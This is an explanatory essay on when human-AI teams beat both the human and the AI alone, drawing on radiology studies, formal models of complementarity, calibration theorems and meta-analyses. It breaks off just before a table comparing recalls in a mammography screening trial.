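# When Humans and AI Decide Better Together: Models of Complementarity and What They Imply for Training

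## AI-assisted decisions and how their accuracy is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans this way, judges consult risk scores when they set bail, and hiring managers use models to screen candidates. The person with the AI is often more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone, even though the usual reason for involving a person is that two judgments should catch more errors than one.

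In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed the answers of twelve radiologists at Italian hospitals who diagnosed each knee scan before and after seeing a simulated AI's output. Their first answers were right 76% of the time and their final answers 77%. The AI was right 80% of the time, so the radiologists would have done better by always copying it.

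The *team* is the human and the AI together, and its score is the accuracy of the final decision. *Augmentation* means that the team is more accurate than the human alone. *Complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, means that the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. The knee radiologists were one point more accurate with the AI than without it, which is augmentation, but they were no more accurate than the AI alone, so there was no complementarity. When can a final decision be more accurate than both the human's judgment and the AI's, and can people learn to make such decisions?

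### One scan, four quantities

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with a contrast dye, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps inside bright vessels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies this work at a large academic health system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool processes each scan as it enters the queue and classifies it as showing a clot or not. If it detects a clot, an orange alert appears in the reading software, with the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. The radiologist examines the scan, decides whether it shows a clot and signs the report.

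Four quantities describe what happened on that scan. Campagner and colleagues label them with letters:

- *X* is the truth: the patient has a clot or does not.
- *H* is the human's unaided judgment, the answer the radiologist would give without the AI.
- *A* is the AI's output.
- *F* is the final decision in the signed report.

An *override* occurs when *F* differs from *A*. The final decision need not follow a fixed rule for combining *H* and *A*, because the radiologist can also use details of the case, such as a blurred image or an unusual symptom.

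Hospitals routinely store *A* and *F*, but *H* and *X* are harder to get. *H* is often a counterfactual, since a radiologist who has already seen the alert cannot report what they would have thought without it. *X* is often unknown because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients whose scan already looked suspicious.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. To measure accuracy, they asked five experienced chest specialists to give a probability for each condition in each of 324 patients, averaged the five, and counted the condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with this panel. The panel is a reasonable stand-in for the truth, and the main findings hold when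 the standard is constructed in several other ways. But the panel also saw each patient's clinical history, which the AI did not, and this makes the panel's judgments harder for the AI to match.

### Accuracy, loss and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of cases decided correctly. It combines two different abilities: *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition whom the reader correctly identifies, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the reader correctly clears. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 and a pooled specificity of 0.86 for AI that detects pulmonary embolism.

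In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show a clot, close to the 10% that radiologists diagnose in that health system. An AI with those pooled figures finds 88 of the clots. It correctly clears 774 of the 900 patients without one and raises 126 false alarms, so its accuracy is 86.2%. A rule that answers "no clot" on every scan has a higher accuracy, 90%, even though it finds none of the clots.

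The useless rule wins because accuracy counts a missed clot and a false alarm as equally bad. Untreated, pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of patients, while a false alarm typically leads to unneeded treatment or further tests. A *loss* function puts the difference into numbers by giving each kind of error its own cost:

loss = (cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms)

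Agarwal and colleagues used radiologists' behaviour to estimate how bad they consider a false alarm relative to a miss. The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The typical radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss. Counting a miss as 1 and a false alarm as 0.5 reverses the ranking on the 1,000 lung scans.

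| Reader | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with sensitivity 0.88 and specificity 0.86 | 12 | 126 | 86.2% | 75 |
| "No clot" on every scan | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 100 |

The AI keeps its lead as long as a false alarm is given less than about 70% of the weight of a miss. Whether a team beats the AI can also depend on this weighting, so a claim of complementarity needs a stated measure. The ratio of one half reflects how radiologists behave, and the relative harm to patients may be quite different.

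The best threshold for calling a scan positive also depends on the harm done by each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the condition, expected harm is lowest when the reader calls the scan positive whenever *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If that ratio is one half, the threshold is a probability of one third. Readers use different thresholds in practice. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists respond by choosing a lower threshold. A radiologist with many false alarms may thus be guarding sensibly against misses they know they cannot rule out. This complicates studies of AI advice, since sensitivity can rise simply because the advice made readers more willing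 to call a scan positive.

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures accuracy without depending on a threshold. Across all pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, it is the share in which the reader gave the patient with the condition a higher probability. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The AI in the chest X-ray experiment had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

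AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are right. A reader is *calibrated* if cases turn out positive as often as the reader's probabilities predict, so that 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% are positive. Suppose a radiologist reports 40% for each of 100 scans, of which only 20 are positive. Since 40% is above one third, the radiologist calls them all positive and causes 80 false alarms, a loss of 40. Calling them all negative would have meant 20 misses, a loss of 20. Calibration alone does not prove skill, because a reader who gives every lung scan in the example a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.

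The main performance measure in the chest X-ray experiment is the absolute distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, coded as 0 or 1. This measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who rightly believes 70% has an expected distance of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Squared distance removes this incentive, and Agarwal and colleagues used it to set the accuracy bonus they offered to some of the radiologists. They also scored the treatment decisions themselves and repeated the analysis after recalibrating each radiologist's probabilities, and found the same overall pattern.

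### Three protocols and what each reveals

The order in which the person and the AI give their answers decides which of the four quantities a researcher can see.

**The human judges first.** The radiologist records an answer, sees the AI's output, and then gives a final answer. If the researcher also has a trustworthy verdict on each case, the data include all four quantities. The knee study worked this way, so its data show how the radiologists' accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, which a log of final decisions alone could not. In 284 readings their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in only 46. In 223 readings their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 202.

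This protocol has a price. A second answer comes after a second look at the scan, so some of the change may have nothing to do with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three designs side by side:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients with and without the AI. This gives a clean comparison of averages, but no radiologist reads the same scan both ways.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that memories could fade. Their answers moved towards an AI prediction on the screen and showed no pull from one they had seen in an earlier session.
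- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. No memory of the AI's output can leak into the unaided answer, but the effect of the AI mixes with the effect of rereading.

Committing to an answer may also change how people treat the advice that follows. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who formed their own diagnosis before seeing an AI agent's evidence with physicians who worked alongside the agent from the start. Those who diagnosed first converged more strongly on the AI's answer but were no more accurate. The knee radiologists, by contrast, mostly kept their first answers. Findings from one protocol may not carry over to a clinic that uses another.

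**The AI's advice comes before or during the reading.** Most deployed tools work like this, including the one for lung scans, where the alert nearly always appeared after the radiologist had opened the case but before the report was final. The researcher sees *A* and *F* but not *H*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since a radiologist who copied the AI would agree on all of them. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, which means accepting wrong advice from a machine despite having reason to reject it. Without the unaided judgment and the truth for each scan, the data fit both explanations. Repeat scans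 help only a little, because just 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and a treated clot may have dissolved by then.

If radiologists are randomly assigned to read scans with the AI or in a control group without it, the difference between the groups is the AI's average effect. This difference doesn't show which radiologist changed their mind on which scan.

**The AI decides alone.** Here *F* equals *A*. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads all the remaining examinations. This is *selective automation*, in which the AI decides some cases and sends the rest to a human.

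When the AI decides a case alone, researchers have no human judgment to observe, and a missed cancer comes to light only through later symptoms, a later screening or an audit. Evidence from the other protocols is a poor substitute. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the main study behind the certificate covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. It also notes that radiologists in the study still read the scans and chose when to use the AI. The study therefore measured *F*, while the certificate covers *A* under a different protocol.

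### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making predictions about people, such as how a patient will respond to treatment. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the information in their head, while statistical prediction uses a formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the statistical method did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, says the book made this comparison central to applied psychology. Later evidence was similar. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician.

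Those studies mostly compared *H* with *A*. They help in choosing between the two, but they show much less about how a person does with the formula's answer in hand. Meehl did see where such a person might help. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula, even if it is excellent on average, because it has no input for broken legs.

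In radiology, too, people have useful information that the AI lacks, though it made only a modest difference in the chest X-ray experiment. The AI was given only the image. A pale patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood; a persistent cough points to pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the clinical history, the average distance between their assessments and the panel's verdict fell by 4%.

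Campagner and colleagues formalized Meehl's idea. The broken-leg condition requires some cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. This can hold even if the AI is better overall at detecting disease and at ruling it out. The condition is also very weak. In the knee study, the radiologist's first answer was right and the AI wrong in 14% of readings. If their errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 15%. Having many such cases therefore doesn't show that the radiologists knew something decisive, and being right at first helps little if a person can't tell which cases those are. The knee radiologists kept their own first answer against the AI's in 440 readings and were right in 202.

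## When a human and an AI together can beat both

The radiologists finished with the right answer in 248 of the knee readings where exactly one of the two initial answers, theirs or the AI's, was right. Always copying the AI would have given them 284 right answers, so they needed at least 285 to beat both.

In terms of loss, complementarity is a strict inequality between averages:

team's average loss < the smaller of the human's average loss and the AI's average loss

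When the human is better than the AI, a team that beats the human also beats the AI, so augmentation and complementarity are the same. When the AI is better, as in the knee study, a team can beat the human without beating the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that augmentation can be a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is an option and only accuracy matters, a team without complementarity is no better than its better member alone.

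### The ceiling on choosing between two answers

Suppose the final decision always equals either the human's answer or the AI's. However well the team chooses, it fails on every case that both get wrong:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of cases in which both are wrong

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would get 20 right, compared with 12 for the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues call the 8 additional answers the team's *inherent* potential, since one member already has them.

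The ceiling exceeds the AI's accuracy by the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right. In the knee study, always choosing the correct answer when either the human or the AI had it would have raised accuracy 14 percentage points above the AI's, to about 94%.

Hemmer and colleagues call the 5 cases that both get wrong *collaborative* potential. To solve them, the team must find an answer that neither member had. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, the AI reports no cancer, and the tumour is benign. The radiologist might work this out after seeing which part of the scan influenced the AI's answer. This is much harder in a yes-or-no decision, because if both are wrong they have given the same answer, and the person would have to reject it. With numerical estimates, averaging can be enough. If a house is worth €300,000 and the human says €280,000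 and the AI €320,000, the average is exactly right.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that the ceiling holds for any loss function and any number of members, and defines complementarity as beating that ceiling. A person who only accepts or rejects advice can never achieve complementarity in this sense. In the 25-case example, the team would have to make fewer than 5 errors. Under the usual definition, which compares the team with the member that is better on average, it would need to make fewer than 13.

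### When the team leans on the right member

How close a team comes to its ceiling depends on whom it follows on which cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by sorting cases into types. Within a type, the human has one error rate and the AI another, and the team's error rate is a weighted average of the two:

team's error = *w* × human's error + (1 − *w*) × AI's error

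The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between types of case. In a yes-or-no decision, a weight of 0.75 on the human could mean that the person keeps their own answer in three quarters of the cases of that type, without being able to tell when they should.

Suppose half of a hospital's lung scans are hard to read because the patient has unusual anatomy, and the other half because any clots are small. The radiologist errs on 10% of the scans with unusual anatomy and 30% of those with small clots. The AI errs on 25% and 10%, respectively.

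| Who gets the weight | Error, unusual anatomy | Error, small clots | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| AI alone | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Equal weights | 17.5% | 20% | 18.75% |
| 0.75 on the better party for each type | 13.75% | 15% | 14.4% |
| 0.75 on the worse party for each type | 21.25% | 25% | 23.1% |
| All on the better party for each type | 10% | 10% | 10% |

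The team does worse than the AI when both members get equal weight. Donahue and colleagues prove that the same is true of any weights that stay fixed across types, because the team's average error then lies between the two members' averages. Complementarity is also impossible if both members' error rates are constant across types, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. In the hospital example, the team beats the AI only when the better member for each type gets more than about 57% of the weight.

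Their general condition can be written as a sum. When the AI is better on average, the team's gain over the AI is

covariance of *w* with the human's advantage − (AI's average lead × average *w*)

where the human's advantage on a type is the AI's error minus the human's. The subtracted term is the price of listening to the weaker member at all, and the covariance is what the team earns by listening selectively. With weights of 0.75 on the better party, the covariance in the hospital example is 4.375 percentage points. The AI leads by 2.5 points on average and the human's average weight is one half, so the price is 1.25 points. The gain is 3.125 points, which takes the error from 17.5% to 14.4%.

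A human and an AI can find the same cases hard and still do better together, but the human's advantage over the AI must vary between cases. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 1.48 grades on one type of record and 0.02 on the other, while an AI is off by 0.53 and 0.47. The first type is harder for both. A team that gives a weight of 0.75 to whichever is better on each type is off by 0.45 grades on average, compared with 0.50 for the AI alone.

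A complementary team can be less accurate than the human alone for some patients. In the hospital example, the error rate for people with unusual anatomy rises from 10% with the radiologist alone to 13.75% with the team. Donahue and colleagues prove that a complementary team can never improve on the human for every type of case, because the AI would then have to be better than the human on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. This becomes a fairness problem if the types correlate with race, sex or income.

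Campagner and colleagues object that fixed weights don't capture how experts judge an AI's output case by case. The model's weights do vary between types of scan, so the objection applies only within a type, but it matters a good deal there. Sending every scan to whichever party is better at its type gives 90% accuracy. If the human's and the AI's errors are independent within each type, both are wrong on only 2.5% of the scans with unusual anatomy and 3% of those with small clots. Always picking the right answer when either party has it would then give about 97% accuracy. To choose better than routing by type does, a person has to recognise individual mistakes.

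### Why the two make different mistakes

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why humans and AIs make different errors. The first is *information asymmetry*, where one has evidence that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the AI has only the image. The second is *capability asymmetry*, where both have the same evidence but process it differently. For example, an AI may detect tiny variations in brightness, while a person can recognise something after seeing a few examples.

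They tested each source in a separate experiment. In one, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI trained on tables of data, and they also saw a photograph of the house that the AI did not have. In the other, people classified images with one of two AI models, one of which differed more from humans in its strengths. Both asymmetries, in information and in strengths, increased the inherent potential and the part of it that teams realised, and the teams achieved complementarity.

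This distinction matters when a person is deciding whether to override the AI. Someone who knows that the AI was not given the photograph has a reason to distrust its estimate, but has no such clue when both have examined the same image. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticize the scheme for being very general and leaving out how people compare and reconcile the two answers.

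Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied a case in which humans and AI had the same evidence. They asked 145 people and five neural networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined two parties' answers and confidence scores into one answer. By their unusual standard, a human paired with a machine shows complementarity only if the pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines.

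In their model, each party gives every category a score, which tends to be higher for the correct one but also contains noise. Let *u* and *v* be the strengths of the human's and the machine's signals relative to the noise, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their scores once the correct answer is taken into account. The merged answer is then as accurate as that of a single party with signal strength

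√[(*u*² + *v*² − 2*ρuv*) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two humans, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines, and only about 0.4 between a human and a machine. Merging two signals of strength 1 gives a combined strength of 1.08 at a correlation of 0.7 and 1.20 at 0.4, so a machine adds more than twice as much as a second human of equal ability. At these correlations, a machine whose signal is a fifth weaker than the human's is still a better partner than that second human, but a much weaker machine is not. Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs won only within a fairly narrow band of differences in accuracy.

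A higher correlation *ρ* between human and machine usually makes the pair less accurate, except when *ρ* exceeds the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger one. Above that ratio, an ideal combiner can use the weaker party's scores to estimate the noise the two share and subtract it.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) models a rule in which a second person settles disagreements between one person and a machine. When humans' decisions are highly correlated with each other but not with the machine's, this rule can beat a majority vote of three humans even if the machine is less accurate than they are. When the correlations are reversed, the rule never beats both the vote and the machine, whatever their accuracies. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several humans and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses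 because humans and AIs made different errors, although the cases were written descriptions rather than patients in a clinic.

The merged strength in Steyvers and colleagues' formula is never below that of the stronger party. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people: access to an AI cannot harm someone who uses its evidence ideally and allows for information overlap, the share of that evidence they already have. The knee radiologists still fell behind the AI, but they lacked an advantage that Steyvers and colleagues' combiner had, since it learned the strengths and the correlation from images with correct labels.

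### Calibrated probabilities are not enough

Could a team manage without such a record if both members at least gave calibrated probabilities? Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration alone cannot guarantee even a much weaker result. Their theorem has four premises:

- The outcome is yes or no, and the measure of success is accuracy.
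- Each member gives a calibrated probability for every case. Alone, each would answer yes whenever that probability exceeds 50%.
- A fixed rule turns these probabilities, and nothing else, into the final answer.
- The rule must be at least as accurate as the *less* accurate member in every possible set of cases.

A rule meets all these conditions only if the team always follows the same member, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the two members' probabilities doesn't meet them, and neither does following whoever is more confident.

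Two hypothetical hospitals show why. In each, a radiologist and an AI read 100 scans and give every scan a probability of either 20% or 60%.

| Radiologist | AI | Scans | Positive at hospital A | Positive at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Both members are calibrated at both hospitals. For example, at each hospital, 30 of the 50 scans to which the radiologist gives 60% are positive. Each member alone is right on 70 scans at either hospital. When they disagree, their average probability is 40%, so a team that averages the two probabilities answers no. It is right on 80 scans at hospital B but only 60 at hospital A, fewer than either member alone. A team that answers yes to every disagreement gets 80 right at A and 60 at B. The team can't tell from the probabilities which hospital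 it is in.

Averaging achieves complementarity at hospital B, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will do so everywhere. Campagner and colleagues overstate this result when they take it to mean that complementarity is generally impossible for uniform rules based only on the members' accuracies.

A team can get around the theorem if it has extra knowledge, and Peng and colleagues describe three forms of it. One is certainty. A calibrated member who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so the team can safely follow them. Tennis tournaments use this arrangement when they leave line calls to a machine, and Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg comes close to it. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be badly wrong in the cases where the other member disagrees.

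It also helps if the human and the AI make their errors independently. If jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror. But nobody can ensure that a human's errors and an AI's are independent.

The remaining option is to learn from past cases how the two members' answers, taken together, relate to the truth. A record of a few hundred disagreements would be enough to tell the two hospitals apart. Peng and colleagues consider this the most promising route, and researchers already use such records to train systems that decide who should handle a case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a system needs detailed enough information about where each member is better. It needs more detail when the human is more expert, and it can never have enough if the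 human relies on information it cannot observe.

### How often teams beat both

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams beat the humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which is called augmentation. They fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, so on average they did not achieve complementarity.

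The results varied widely between experiments and depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI did better alone. When the humans did better, the teams beat them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the teams fell 0.54 short of it. On decision tasks, the teams did 0.27 worse than the better of the two. On tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did 0.19 better, though this could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

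Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

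Donahue and colleagues' formula suggests another explanation. The AI led by 18 points on the hotel reviews, so giving any weight to their own view lowered people's accuracy a lot, and the gains from selective trust would have had to be large to make up for it. On the birds, the humans led by only 8 points, so there was less to make up for. Both explanations fit the averages, but an experiment that recorded people's unaided answers on every case could distinguish them.

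*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It reanalyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that the average was negative because researchers paid too little attention to human learning in their experiments. The average also reflects the tasks researchers chose and the AI systems they used, which date from 2023 or earlier.

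Evidence from medicine is similar. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* gives a milder account of what is apparently the same review, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues. In that account, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity occurred less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

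Most of the 140 studies surveyed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from teaming, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently. A benefit over the unaided clinician would only be augmentation, since the team might still do worse than the AI alone.

The Medical Economics article discusses a *JAMA* essay that argues from such findings that keeping physicians in the loop to correct a superior AI will probably make care worse. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI. The averages support a warning about current practice, but they don't show that physicians have nothing to add, because an AI can be better on average and still be worse on some types of case. In Donahue and colleagues' model, only an AI that is at least as good as the physician on every type rules out complementarity.

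*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with a more recent AI, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

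The best method Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. This method assigned questions to the humans when the AI's confidence was low, but the AI was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether an answer was right no better than chance.

They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

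The 0.4-point gain is too small for a test of this size to detect reliably. The participants were members of the public, too, and specialists might well have been right on more of the questions the AI got wrong. A stronger AI would leave fewer such questions. Even here, people and the AI made somewhat different errors. In one deception task, people were good at catching social manipulation, while the AI was better at catching technical threats.

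### The size of the gain and its price

Xu and colleagues' best method beat the more accurate of the human and the AI by 0.4 points, and the bird identifiers' team did so by 9. Both count as complementary under the usual definition. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán object that this yes-or-no standard ignores the size of the gain and the time, effort, training and supervision it requires. It also ignores the absolute level of accuracy, so a poor reader and a poor AI can meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. And because the standard requires knowing the correct answers for past cases, a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the current patient.

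They reply that complementarity is still useful as evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable. They draw on *reliabilism*, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient usually cannot check a diagnosis made with an AI, but can ask whether this way of making diagnoses has a good record. Past complementarity on the same task is one piece of evidence that it does. Others are performance that holds up when the AI is updated, a task that measures what it should, and people who are competent and properly supervised.

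On this view, a team may be reliable enough to use even if it does slightly worse than its AI alone, and beating both members doesn't guarantee that it is. The team's record also comes from a particular process, so earlier results become weaker evidence if the hospital replaces the AI or the radiologists change how they use it.

Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to aim for *efficient complementarity*, in which the gain in accuracy justifies the effort it takes. They argue that if a team beats both of its members only through constant monitoring, long deliberation or extensive retraining, the design may merely have shifted the burden onto its users.

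## How much the AI adds to what the human already knows

Comparing the accuracy of two AI tools can mislead a hospital choosing between them, because its radiologists may already notice most of what the more accurate tool detects. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues therefore distinguish how useful an AI is alone from how useful it is to a particular person.

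They treat the radiologist's reading *H* and the AI's output *A* as *signals*, pieces of evidence about the truth. The *value* of a signal is the loss it removes when someone uses it ideally:

value of a signal = loss of the best decision without evidence − loss of the best decisions with the signal

An ideal user knows how often each finding occurs with each outcome, and always picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. The value of a signal therefore depends on the decision it informs. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines value in the same way, because information is often valuable for what people can do with it.

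Of the 1,000 lung scans, 100 have clots, and a false alarm counts half as much as a miss. The best policy without evidence is to call every scan negative, which gives a loss of 100. The AI's loss was 75, so its value is 25.

The *marginal value* of the AI is what it removes on top of the human's own evidence:

marginal value of the AI = value of both signals together − value of the human's signal

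### Why an accurate AI can add little

Suppose a radiologist finds 90% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the other patients. The radiologist's loss is 32.5, which makes their reading worth 67.5. Suppose also that the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, both among patients with a clot and among those without one.

An ideal user would then overrule the radiologist only when the radiologist suspects a clot and the AI does not. On average this happens on 49.5 of the scans, of which 10.8 (22%) show a clot. That is below the threshold of one third, so the ideal user calls these scans negative. This adds 10.8 misses and removes 38.7 false alarms, which lowers the loss by about 8.6. The AI is therefore worth about 8.6 to this radiologist, compared with 25 alone. Its alerts on scans that the radiologist has cleared add nothing, because only 7% of those scans show a clot, which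 is also below the threshold.

An AI that only summarised what the radiologist had already seen in a scan would add almost no value for the radiologist, but it could still be very useful to a doctor who cannot read scans.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the two radiologists who read each mammogram in a German programme. Among 15,356 women, the radiologists and the AI together found 115 breast cancers. The AI flagged 102 of these and the average radiologist 88. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that one average radiologist with the AI would have flagged 111, 23 more than without it. The two radiologists together flagged 105, so the AI added only 10 to their total. Finding those 10 meant recalling 149 more women for further tests. These figures exclude cancers that all three readers missed.

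### Why two weak signals can add much

Two signals about a rare disease can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not.

Of 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The doctor flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy people, so a patient the doctor flags has about a 6.5% chance of being ill. If an equally accurate AI makes errors independently of the doctor, both flag 49 of the ill patients but only about 10 of the healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has about an 83% chance of being ill. Each flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70, from 1:999 to 70:999 and then to 4,900:999.

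Suppose doctors treat only when the probability exceeds one third. A single flag then never leads to treatment, so neither the doctor's signal nor the AI's has any value alone, and the loss stays at 100. With both signals, an ideal user treats the patients with two flags. The loss falls to 56, with 51 from misses and 5 from false alarms, so the AI's marginal value is 44.

This result assumes that the doctor and the AI make independent errors. If the same harmless shadows misled both, they would flag the same healthy people, and a second flag would leave the probability much closer to 6.5%.

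How much the AI adds also depends on the threshold for acting. If a flag leads only to a cheap test, so that a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as a miss, one flag is enough to act on. Each signal is then worth 60 alone and the two are worth 71 together, so the AI adds only 11 to what the doctor knows.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general rule behind this reversal, which is that a signal that can't change the decision by itself can't reduce the value of another signal. For example, if the doctor's evidence alone never changes the decision, its value is zero, so the AI's marginal value equals the value of both signals together. That is at least the value of the AI alone, because an ideal user can ignore the doctor's evidence.

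Two signals that each change decisions on their own can still make each other more valuable if they settle different questions. In an example by Shah and colleagues with three possible states of the world, seeing one such signal more than doubled the value of the other. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which the task is to say whether two coin tosses came out differently. Seeing only one toss doesn't help at all, but seeing both gives the answer.

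A Swedish screening trial with 54,991 women shows how much agreement between a person and an AI can matter. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared mammograms flagged by radiologists with those flagged by an AI. After a mammogram was flagged, a panel decided whether to recall the woman. The rates below come from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, and the last column is their product.

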